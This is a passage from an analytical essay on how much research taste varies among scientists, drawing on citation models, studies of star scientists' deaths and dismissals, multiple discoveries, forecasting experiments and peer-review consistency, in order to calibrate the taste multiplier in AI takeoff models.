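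The figure of 4.1 also depends on which researchers are studied. Janosov and colleagues calculated that luck accounts for 52% to 56% of the variance in log impact in the scientific fields whose figures they discuss, compared with 82% for the physicists. The share was 52% in theoretical computer science, which is probably the closest of their fields to AI. If Q accounted for 48% of the physicists' total variance instead of 18%, the ratio would be about 10, which is enough for clear acceleration in the December model.

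Part of this gap probably comes from whom each study included. The physicists all published in one family of journals and stayed active for at least 20 years, whereas Janosov and colleagues included anyone with at least ten papers in a whole discipline. If people in one specialism cite one another more than people in another do, the model attributes the difference to Q, although it has nothing to do with the individual. But the 20-year requirement removes scientists who did badly and left, which would make the physicists' Qs too similar. The physicists seem the closer comparison for an AI company, where the median researcher has already survived tough selection, though AI companies hire from several specialisms.

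### What the personal factor contains

Q includes taste in choosing problems as well as skill in carrying them out, even though everyone in the model draws projects from the same distribution. Nobody can observe p and Q separately, so if a scientist's projects are always twice as promising as other people's, the scientist's citations double and the fitting procedure assigns the doubling to Q.

Q also includes much else. The two senior figures behind the model describe Q differently in *New study*, a Northeastern University news release. To Albert-László Barabási, Q reflects ability, education and knowledge, or how good a scientist is at picking an idea and turning it into a discovery, which is close to a definition of research taste. Roberta Sinatra, the first author, said that Q "is not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but of how the scientific community perceives their output, and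 that it may reflect where they studied and work, and even their gender. The model can't show which description is right, because its mathematics is the same whatever Q consists of.

Q hardly changes over a researcher's career. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95% of them, the two values of Q differed by no more than luck in individual papers would produce. This counts against the idea that citations per paper differ because luck slowly accumulates over 20 years, since Q would then drift. But a stable Q is consistent with both innate ability and an advantage that someone gains early and keeps.

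The stability of Q also makes it harder to equate Q with taste. Researchers usually expect judgement to improve with practice, and a new scientist's supervisor often chooses the problem, yet first papers are as likely as later ones to be a scientist's best. Perhaps taste forms before people start publishing. Or perhaps students with good supervisors rely on their supervisors' taste at first and develop their own later, in which case Q partly measures who a person works with. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to Q, but that wouldn't remove the advantage of always having good collaborators.

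*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) finds that a constant Q captures differences between scientists well but cannot describe how a scientist's impact changes within a career. These changes include hot streaks, which are periods of unusually successful work. A company that picks its best researcher based on the past three years may be picking someone in the middle of a hot streak. The ratio it measures between that researcher and the others would then be higher than the ratio over their whole careers.

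A more basic objection is that citations may not reflect a paper's merits. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to another, which suggest that scientists copy about 80% of citations from other papers' lists. A paper that happens to get a few early citations will then collect more, whatever its merits. In the simplest copying model, success is completely random, so the model can't explain why some scientists consistently do well. The paper accepts this, but shows that an improved version can also reproduce the evidence for Q. The physicists' data therefore establish that some people's papers consistently attract more citations, but not how much of this is due to the papers' content.

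### Fame and money

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for the same contribution. They also attract money and good students, which help them do better work. Small early differences can therefore grow into large ones, a process known as cumulative advantage. Extra credit and extra resources would both inflate a productivity ratio based on citations, but an AI company needs to distinguish them because only the resources produce more research.

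In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) isolated the effect of credit by studying biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators, a prestigious award that comes with funding. They looked only at articles that the winners had published before the award, since the new money could not have improved those. They paired each article with a very similar one that had been following the same citation trend, written by a close contender who had not won. If citations to the winner's article rose after the award relative to citations to the paired article, fame was the likely cause.

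Citations did rise, but the effect was small and short-lived. When Azoulay and colleagues controlled for the quality of the scientist but not of each article, the effect was much larger, so cruder studies have probably exaggerated the role of fame. The boost was bigger for articles in less prominent journals and new areas of science, and for lesser-known winners. Azoulay told MIT News that it was stronger where people had more reason to be unsure about the quality of the science or the scientist.

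An effect of this size seems unlikely to produce a fourfold difference in citations per paper. But everyone in the study, including those who lost, was already an established scientist. The gap in fame between such people and an unknown researcher is much larger than the gap the award created, and may matter more. Azoulay and colleagues describe a study by Simcoe and Waguespack of announcements of proposed internet standards, which sometimes hid authors' names behind "et al.", more or less at random. Proposals lost more downloads when the hidden name was well known, so people reading the announcements were evidently using names to decide what deserved attention.

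Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) studied the effect of funding using the Veni grant, a Dutch award for early-career researchers. Reviewers score the applications, and those above a threshold get funding. Applicants just above and just below it are almost equally good, so later differences between them should come mainly from the grant. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the narrow winners later accumulated more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers. *Inequality in science funding* (2018) reports that narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds were also 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018.

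One decision between nearly equal applicants thus led to a twofold difference in resources, partly because losers stopped competing and winners had more resources to spend on further applications. This can happen even if reviewers aren't swayed by past success. It means that a study of top scientists includes many professors who were a little luckier than people who never appear in it.

Doubling someone's funding probably doesn't double their impact. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared the grants of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines with their number of papers, citations, citations to their best paper and number of highly cited papers over four years. All of these rose only weakly with funding, and large grants produced less impact per dollar than small ones. Researchers who also had money from a second federal council were no more productive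 than those who didn't. If impact grew with the square root of funding, for instance, a scientist whose funding doubled three times by luck would have eight times the money and 2.8 times the impact.

The physicists' careers fit cumulative advantage that acts mainly on the number of papers. Those who eventually wrote a very highly cited paper almost tripled their yearly output over their careers, while the output of the least successful barely grew. The gap in Q did not widen in the same way. Some of the 5.9-fold ratio in the number of papers may well be accumulated advantage, but the 4.1-fold ratio in Q must have come from something present near the start of their careers.

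Persistent differences in productivity don't by themselves reveal their cause. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) followed 320,000 late-career scientists and found that most had stayed in the high or low productivity class they entered early on. This fits cumulative advantage and the rival "sacred spark" theory, in which some people simply have more drive and ability for research, equally well. *The European research elite* (2025) gives some support to the sacred spark theory. In its survey of academics in 11 countries, the features of people's institutions did little to predict who would be highly productive. But such surveys rely on academics' own descriptions of their workplaces and can't show how productive the same person would be somewhere else.

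### Institutions and the people they supply

Comparing scientists who move, or who start in different places with similar records, is a better test. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way et al., 2019) followed 2,453 early-career computer scientists at North American universities and found that the prestige of their current department drove their later productivity, but the prestige of the department where they had trained did not. If elite departments published more only because they hired more talented people, training at one should also have predicted productivity, since top departments select their students too.

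Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that faculty at prestigious universities are more productive mostly because they have more labour, in the form of paid graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. *Young Male and Female Scientists* describes their detailed productivity data on 78,000 American faculty members in 25 disciplines. From these data they built matched pairs of mid-career researchers, 778 people in all, in which one moved to a university with more funded labour available and the other to a university with less. The additional labour made research groups larger, and larger groups wrote more papers. Zhang and colleagues' own article, *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, adds that the number of papers faculty wrote without their group members hardly increased with prestige.

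Estimates of a taste multiplier should mostly exclude the extra papers that larger research groups produce, because those papers probably come from running more experiments. Zhang and colleagues explain the gap between elite and ordinary universities, but there is also a great deal of inequality within each type of university. Ability could still explain differences between researchers with groups of the same size, and those differences can be large.

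Impact may depend on institutions in another way. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) compares American faculty who trained abroad with the rest, first overall and then only among people at the same institution, in the same field, at the same rank and in the same year:

| Extra output of foreign-trained faculty, per person per year | Overall | Among comparable colleagues |
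|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Papers in the most cited 1% | 0.09 | About 0 |

Comparing colleagues at the same institution left nearly four-fifths of the difference in volume but removed 96% of the difference in top papers. This looks like the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result, with impact depending more on the institution and volume more on the researcher. But good institutions may hire people who would have written top papers anywhere, so the comparison can remove real differences in ability along with the advantages of the place. The study also compares group averages, and people can differ enormously within two groups that have the same average.

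### What remains for ability

None of these studies measures how much of Q comes from the researcher and how much from circumstances. The next table gives the ratio of the best of 1,000 researchers to the median for several possible splits. It covers the physicists and a broader population in which Q accounts for 48% of the variance in impact, as Janosov and colleagues found in theoretical computer science.

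| Share of the variance in Q that belongs to the researcher | Ratio, physicists | Ratio, broader population |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Three-quarters | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Half | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| A quarter | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The ratio falls fairly slowly as circumstances explain more of the variance. Even if they explain half of it among the physicists, personal differences alone would give the best researcher's papers 2.7 times the median impact. The AI Futures Model's ratio of 3.7 requires about 85% of the variance among the physicists to be personal, or about a third of the variance in the broader population. Personal differences also include skill at experiments or writing, so, as in Shockley's list, the ratio for taste alone should be lower than the ratio for all personal differences combined.

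Coauthorship has the opposite effect, because shared credit brings people's Qs closer together. Sinatra and colleagues repeated their analysis with credit divided unequally among authors and had to change the model's parameters only slightly, but any such division is partly guesswork.

A ratio of around 4 is modest compared with other kinds of work. A lognormal distribution with the physicists' spread gives the top 1% of people about 3% of the total, and the AI Futures Model's assumption gives them slightly less. *How much does performance differ between people?* reports that the top 1% account for 3% to 3.7% of output in fairly simple jobs such as cook or mail carrier, and for 4% to more than 80% in fields with larger differences. Taste would then vary about as much among researchers as output does among mail carriers. That seems low for such a complex skill, although the figures for the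 other fields include the effects of luck, fame and resources, and the physicists' Q includes these only partly.

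## What happens to a field when leading scientists die or leave

If circumstances explain part of a leading scientist's success, another scientist with the same laboratory, grants and students might have achieved much of it too. A publication record can't settle this because it doesn't show what others would have done in that scientist's place.

One way to estimate how much a leading scientist matters to a field is to compare the field before and after they leave. Economists have studied sudden deaths, dismissals and waves of emigration, because a fatal heart attack or a political purge has little to do with how promising the research was. Most other departures are poor tests, since people often retire or move when their research is going badly, and the field might have slowed down anyway.

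Studies of a scientist's death or departure usually compare two changes. Suppose the co-authors of a scientist who died go from 10 papers a year to 11, while similar co-authors of a living scientist go from 10 to 12. Both groups publish more than before, but the first group publishes 8% fewer papers than it probably would have without the death.

### Co-authors of scientists who died suddenly

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) starts from 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, selected by grants, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 112 had died suddenly at 67 or younger while still doing research. On average, these 112 stars had written 140 papers and had 47 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The study matched nearly every co-author with a co-author of a star who was still alive. The two scientists in each pair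 were similar in career age, earlier output, and how often and how recently they had worked with their star.

After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched scientists, or by 5% excluding papers written with the star. This measure of output gives more weight to papers in highly cited journals. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of ending, so grief is an unlikely cause.

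A 5.3% loss for each of 47 co-authors adds up to the output of about 2.5 average co-authors. The stars had written 1.6 times as many papers as the average co-author. By this rough calculation, which ignores anyone who gained from the death, a star contributed more through other people's papers than through their own. That supports Kwa's objection to the December model, which assumes that the best researchers improve only their own share of the research.

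The co-authors could have lost a partner with rare skills, a patron or a source of ideas. If rare skills were the main loss, the closest and most recent partners should have suffered most, but they did not do significantly worse than the rest. The median co-author had written only one paper with the star, and the last joint paper was nine years old on average. The loss of a patron doesn't fit the evidence well either. Former students did no worse than other co-authors, and neither did co-authors whose star had served on a government funding panel or had known scientists who did. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that some stars had helped their co-authors with journal editors.

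The loss of the star's ideas fits the evidence better. Output fell by about 17% among the quarter of co-authors whose topics were closest to the star's, and by 6.5% among the rest. It also fell by about 11% after the death of a very highly cited star and by 3% after the death of a less cited one, although chance could explain that difference. There was no similar difference between stars with unusually large grants and other stars. A more recent study of the same kind, *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026), used what collaborators published and cited to measure how close they were intellectually. High-quality output fell significantly only among the close collaborators.

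Research taste may well be part of what these co-authors lost, since a star who picks good problems also shows others what to work on. But losing the star's new methods and specialist knowledge would produce the same pattern.

### Outsiders who move in afterwards

The co-authors' loss need not be a loss to their field, because other people may take over the work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at everyone who published on the same topics as 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003. They found similar results whether the star died suddenly or after a long illness.

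Azoulay and colleagues defined a subfield as the articles most similar in wording and keywords to one of a star's recent papers. For a 1998 paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, this gave 72 related articles. The stars who died had 3,076 of these subfields. For comparison, the researchers built 31,142 more around papers by living stars of similar age. These papers had appeared in the same journals and years as those of the stars who died, and had similar numbers of authors and citations.

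After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, an increase that could be due to chance. Research grants followed the same pattern.

The extra papers were unusually good, at least by citations:

| Citation rank among all papers of the same year | Change in the number of papers by non-collaborators |
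|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work increased by 14%, while the number that cited some of it did not increase.

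It's less clear why outsiders had stayed away. Few stars could have kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government funding panel and three had edited a journal. The growth was 13% in subfields that had lost a star with above-median citations and 4% in the others, so outsiders may have been reluctant to compete with someone so eminent. The growth was also smaller where the star's collaborators had more influence over grants, but those subfields may differ in other ways too.

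The stars may have been holding back better directions. The subfields that grew most had been losing momentum in the star's last years, which suggests that some stars kept using an approach after it stopped working well. If so, a scientist can be excellent at choosing experiments within an approach and still make the field worse at choosing between approaches. The same could happen in an AI company where one respected researcher decides which projects get compute.

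But outsiders might also stay away because the star is so good that they expect to be beaten to the solution. The figures leave out the star's own papers, so we can't tell from them whether the newcomers fully replaced the star. Suppose a star writes three top papers in a decade and non-collaborators write five. If the star dies and the others then write 38% more, the subfield gets 6.9 top papers per decade instead of 8.

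The newcomers published more in the dead scientist's subfield and correspondingly less in others, so their total output did not rise. Some of the subfield's gain came because other subfields got less research, and Azoulay and colleagues don't claim that science as a whole benefited.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Within two years, German universities had dismissed 14% of their physicists, 13% of their chemists and 18% of their mathematicians, among them Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost several of their best people and others lost nobody.

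Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used these differences to measure how much scientists benefit from good colleagues. He followed everyone who taught physics, chemistry or mathematics at the 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938, and compared those who kept their jobs in affected departments with those in unaffected ones. He found that losing colleagues had no effect on their publications in any of the three subjects, even when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism. In the published version (2012), he concludes that even very high-quality scientists do not affect the productivity of colleagues in the same place.

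Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it more. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for a comparison. Most of the co-authors worked at different universities, which helps explain how scientists could depend on their co-authors but not on their departments.

Unlike in the American life sciences, scientists who had not written with the dismissed person in the previous four years did not become less productive. Physicists who lost an excellent co-author seem to have recovered within a few years. The results may differ because most dismissed scientists kept working abroad, so their former colleagues could still read their papers and write to them, whereas a death ends both the joint work and the supply of new ideas.

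For the same reason, finding no effect on departments doesn't prove that good scientists contribute nothing to others. If all physicists in Germany learned from Einstein's papers, losing him would have hurt those in Berlin and Munich equally, and comparing the two cities would show no effect.

Doctoral students had fewer ways to make up for the loss. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied mathematics students whose departments had lost professors of differing quality. A one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. Students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Supervisors often choose a student's first problem and teach the student to recognise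 a good one, so taste could explain part of these effects. But supervisors also write references, and a student whose professor had fled the country may have struggled to find a job just for lack of one.

Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares how the dismissals and Allied bombing affected departments. Losing 10% of its scientists lastingly reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing a star reduced a department's output far more, because stars attract other successful scientists.

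A department can lose more than science does, however, because a good chemist who turns down a job at a department that has lost its star presumably does research somewhere else. Buildings and equipment also sometimes matter more than this evidence suggests. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes a study of fires, floods and explosions in which scientists who lost specialised equipment had a large and lasting fall in output. So a good researcher's output depends partly on equipment that would also make a less able one more productive.

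### Soviet mathematicians and American jobs

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated to the United States. They were very strong in some areas of mathematics and had done little in others, so some American mathematicians faced much more new competition than others.

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that after Soviet mathematicians arrived, Americans whose research overlapped with theirs published less and produced fewer major papers. Some moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. If the main effect of excellent colleagues were to spread good ideas, these Americans should have become more productive. The newcomers' work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total amount of mathematics.

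Competition for a fairly fixed number of jobs and journal pages is a likely explanation. If a university has one position and hires a Soviet mathematician, the American who would have got it may get a heavier teaching load or leave research. The number of papers stays about the same, and could do so even if the newcomer's papers were much better, because a journal that prints 50 papers a year doesn't print 60 when their quality improves. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the mathematicians differed in ability.

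Borjas and Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* examines the mathematicians who stayed behind. Those who worked on similar topics to the emigrants had competed strongly with them, so a rival's departure could benefit them. Mathematicians also benefited from excellent peers, but through working with them directly.

### Why losing a colleague can hurt, help or make no difference

Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to study company inventors whose co-inventor had died early. Eight years after the death, the survivors' citation-weighted patent count was 15% lower, and their earnings 4% lower, than they would otherwise have been. The effect came mainly from close teams with experience of working together.

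Most of the inventors who died were not stars, yet their deaths seem to have reduced their partners' output more than the deaths of eminent life scientists reduced their co-authors' output. The comparison is rough, since patents aren't papers and the inventors had often worked together more closely. But it shows that a large drop in collaborators' output after someone's death need not mean that the person had exceptional ability, because two average inventors who understand each other well can each be hard for the other to replace.

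| Relationship to the person who died or left | Group | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Recent co-author | German physicists and chemists | 13% and 16.5% lower |
| Co-inventor | American inventors | 15% lower after eight years |
| Co-author, often from years earlier | American life scientists | 5% to 8% lower |
| Colleague in the same department | German scientists | No effect found |
| Non-collaborator in the same subfield | American life scientists | 8.6% higher |

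These groups all lose what the departed scientist gave them, and some gain the resources that scientist was using. Co-authors lose a partner and often a source of ideas. Students lose a teacher before they have contacts of their own. Waldinger, in *Peer Effects in Science*, uses this to explain why departments matter so much more to students than to professors. Colleagues in the same department may lose very little if they never worked with the scientist. Competitors lose access to some new ideas, but they gain jobs, grants and open problems.

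In Germany, few colleagues could gain in this way, because universities were slow to fill the empty posts. The physicist Max Wien complained in late 1934 that 17 of 100 professorial chairs were vacant, when he would have expected two or three. Waldinger also found that scientists in the affected departments were no more likely to be promoted. New opportunities are therefore less likely to have hidden any harm from losing good colleagues.

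An AI company contains all these relationships at once. If its best researcher leaves, close colleagues lose a partner, but someone else gets the researcher's compute. The company loses only the difference between what the two would have achieved with that compute, plus the effect on colleagues. These studies all measure effects on other people, so they are most useful for estimating the effect on colleagues.

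### How much sooner a discovery comes

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that discoveries become almost inevitable once the knowledge they depend on exists. If so, even the most brilliant scientists only make discoveries happen sooner.

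How much sooner leading scientists make a discovery than others would have varies a great deal. Charles Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did, but he didn't publish it until 1858, after Wallace sent him the same idea. Without Darwin, the idea would have appeared at about the same time, but without the mass of evidence he had collected for it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and nobody rediscovered them until 1900. Biology gained almost nothing from his 34-year lead because hardly anyone noticed his work.

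Robert Merton, who described the Matthew effect, examined 264 multiple discoveries in more detail. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 17 had four. Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance alone would produce similar numbers. He imagined 1,000 people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two people would grab the same apple 184 times, three people 61 times, and four people 15 times.

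The apple analogy also gives a rough idea of how replaceable a discoverer is. Anyone who grabs an apple has a 37% chance of being the only one to do so. If science worked like this, other people would have independently made 63% of any scientist's discoveries.

This makes everyone more replaceable but leaves the relative differences between people unchanged. Suppose a star reaches for ten apples and a median scientist for one. Without the star, the world would lose about 3.7 apples, and without the median scientist about 0.37, so the star is still ten times as valuable. The ratio would change only if stars chose more or less crowded problems than other people. If an average of two other people were reaching for each of the star's apples, only 14% of the star's discoveries would be unique, and the world would lose 1.4 apples instead of 3.7. Good taste could lead a scientist either to important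 problems that attract everyone or to promising ones that others have overlooked.

Merton thought that other people would have made any one of a great scientist's discoveries, but that no single person would have made them all. He found that 30 other scientists had between them also made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries.

The 30 scientists who duplicated parts of Kelvin's work also made other discoveries, and some, such as Hermann von Helmholtz, were about as eminent as he was. Even if all of them had been exactly as productive as Kelvin, different people would have duplicated different parts of his work, so their number doesn't show that he was worth 30 other scientists.

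Another problem with lists of multiple discoveries is that historians decide what counts as the same discovery. The lists also miss projects that scientists abandoned because someone else had published first. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein avoided much of these problems by studying races to determine the structures of proteins. Teams register a structure in a shared database before they publish it, so Hill and Stein could identify pairs of teams that had worked on the same protein without knowing each other's results. The losing team was only slightly less likely to publish than the winner, although its paper received fewer citations.

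When two teams race to study the same protein, the winner brings the finding forward by perhaps a few months, because the other team has already done most of the work. These races provide little evidence on how long others would take to think of an unusual question, because the next protein to study is often obvious and many biologists can recognise its importance.

The expected delay from losing a star scientist can also be much smaller when averaged over all discoveries than when averaged over only the star's own. Suppose the rest of a field would take ten years on average to find something, with the same chance of success every year, and the star's yearly chance is a tenth of their combined chance. With the star, the average wait falls to 9.1 years, so losing the star delays a discovery by 0.9 years on average. But in the one case in 11 where the star would get there first, the others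 would need another ten years on average.

### From the loss to a field to one researcher's taste

A field can lose little when a star leaves even if the taste multiplier is large, because one person does only a small part of the field's work. The next table gives the loss when a median researcher takes over the departing star's budget. It assumes that everyone runs the same number of experiments, everyone except the star has median taste, and people don't affect one another's work.

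| Other researchers in the field | Loss if the star has 3.7 times the median taste | Loss if the star has 10 times the median taste |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 45% |
| 50 | 5% | 15% |
| 200 | 1% | 4% |

A 5% loss could mean the loss of a star with 3.7 times the median taste among about 50 other researchers, or one with 10 times the median among about 170. Small losses are also hard to detect. In the study of subfields, the margin of error for total publications was about six percentage points either way. Even if the study had counted the stars' own papers, it could easily have missed the loss of the star in the smaller field.

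The stars in these studies are also less exceptional than the best researchers in the takeoff models. They made up about 5% of American academic life scientists, so a typical one would be around the 97.5th percentile. With the December model's spread of taste, such a star would have 2.3 times the median researcher's taste, compared with 3.7 times for the best of 1,000 researchers. Since Azoulay and colleagues chose the stars based on their grants, citations, patents and prizes, their advantage in taste is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

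To measure taste from a star scientist's sudden death or departure, a study would have to follow the star's laboratory as well as the star's colleagues. If a median scientist inherited the same budget, equipment and staff, the change in the laboratory's results per experiment would be close to a taste multiplier. The comparison would be imperfect, because the successor would also inherit the star's unfinished projects, and the staff might leave. None of the studies of deaths and dismissals measures this change.

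## Tests of researchers under common conditions

When researchers all get the same task and information, fame, budgets and staff cannot explain why their results differ. In some tests of this kind, people predict experimental results or judge other people's work, which is close to research taste. In others, they write programs under a time limit, which mostly measures skill at carrying out work.

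### Predicting what an experiment will show

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a tedious task under 15 different schemes of pay or encouragement. The average forecast was close to the real results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with similar experiments did not predict accuracy. As a group, the experts forecast the results more accurately than non-experts but were no better at ranking the 15 schemes, which is the skill that matters most for choosing between experiments.

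This counts against using citations to measure judgement, at least among people eminent enough to be invited. It also suggests that a company can get much of the benefit of a very good forecaster by averaging the forecasts of ordinary ones, because their errors partly cancel. An AI that matched the best forecaster would then add less than a comparison with the median individual implies.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had produced results. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, and a few qualified as "superforecasters". Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study didn't help. Confident forecasters were less accurate than hesitant ones.

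These results can't be converted into a top-to-median ratio. A forecaster whose errors are half as large as the median forecaster's doesn't necessarily get twice as much from an experiment, because two forecasters with different errors may still choose the same experiment.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) studied AI research itself, using a task closer to the choice that a laboratory faces. Experts in natural language processing read about two ideas with the same aim, such as two ways to get round a chatbot's safety rules, and predicted which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They were right about 49% of the time, no better than chance. A language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 64.4% of the time, so the descriptions contained useful information that the experts missed.

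The pairs came from conference papers, so the experts never had to reject the many ideas that fail too badly to publish. They also couldn't run a small pilot experiment, as a researcher in a company could. If the median expert is only guessing, a better one could score much higher, but an average score can't show whether anyone did. *TastyBench* tests whether language models can predict how quickly papers gain citations, but it doesn't show how well humans do at this, because its developers had no human scores for comparison.

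### Two committees, one paper

Judging finished research should be easier, since reviewers can see the results. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how well its reviewers agree by sending a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first test, which Cortes and Lawrence ran in 2014. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test on 882 papers in 2021, with almost the same result (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Each committee rejected about 51% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77% expected if they had decided at random.

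Agreement was lowest on which papers were best. The two committees in 2021 chose 29 and 25 papers for special attention, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into a part that other reviewers shared, a part for the reviewer's general generosity, and a part for the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. With generosity removed, shared and personal opinion each explained half of the variation. The personal half could be noise or taste that some reviewers have and others lack, and telling which requires an outside measure of quality.

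Citations are one such measure, though an imperfect one. Seven years later, the 414 accepted papers' citations had no significant correlation with their review scores (0.05, standard error 0.05). This is partly because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, but that probably doesn't fully explain it. A correlation of 0.3 among all submissions would still be about 0.15 among the top 23%. Among the rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not at recognising good ones.

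That distinction matters for taste multipliers because if nearly every competent researcher can spot a bad idea, the best researcher gains no advantage over the median by doing so. The advantage has to come from telling good ideas from excellent ones, and the reviewers' shared opinion was almost no help with that. But a reviewer spends a few hours on a stranger's paper, while a researcher at an AI company may have thought about the same kind of problem for years.

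### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark from a programme run by the AI company Anthropic. It measures whether language models share experienced people's preferences about AI safety research, so its builders first had to find preferences that people share. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field judged proposals instead of finished papers. They scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

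At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. The usual summary is that discussion and confidence raised this to 68%, but Baig and colleagues' detailed figures show that discussion alone did not help:

| Judgements included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

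The strongly confident judgements made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%, with a range of 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit removes. The estimate is 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. One person supplied about 40% of the final preferences.

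The 77% therefore applies to clear-cut cases, but researchers choosing what to work on next also have to judge the less clear ones. Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they made different predictions about results, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Only the first reason is clearly a difference in the judgement that a taste multiplier describes.

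Agreement also reveals less about ability than it seems to. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges with independent errors recognise it with probabilities a and b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

An agreement of 53% could mean that both judges are right 62% of the time, and so have equally good taste. It could also mean that one is always right and the other is right 53% of the time, which is the largest difference possible. The formula rules out only that both are right more than 62% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the data can't narrow this down further.

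Confidence may be a poor substitute for the missing results. It was associated with more agreement among the safety researchers, but with lower accuracy among the social science forecasters. Confident people may agree because they share the same conventional view.

### How much a small edge is worth

Even if a test measured accuracy, it would not measure the value of the ideas a researcher picks. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 out of 100 ideas. Ninety-nine are worth about 1 unit of progress each, and one is worth 100. Gil picks at random and has a 10% chance of including the 100-unit idea, so his ten picks are worth about 20 units on average. Hana is no better than Gil at judging ordinary ideas but has a 30% chance of including the 100-unit idea. Her picks are worth about 40 units on average, which gives her a taste multiplier of 2 relative to Gil.

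Hana's skill would barely show in a test on random pairs. Only 2% of the possible pairs include the big idea, so even someone who always recognised it would score 51% instead of 50%. But if the big idea were worth 2 units instead of 100, Hana's skill would raise the laboratory's progress by only 2%.

More realistic payoffs allow a rough conversion from accuracy to taste. Suppose the values of ideas are lognormal with a spread of σ, and a researcher's estimates have a correlation of r with the logarithms of those values. If both follow a bell curve, the researcher picks the better of two random ideas with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to an r of 0.31, and 70% to 0.59. The hundredth of ideas that the researcher likes best then contains this share of the whole pool's value:

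share = Φ(r × σ − 2.33)

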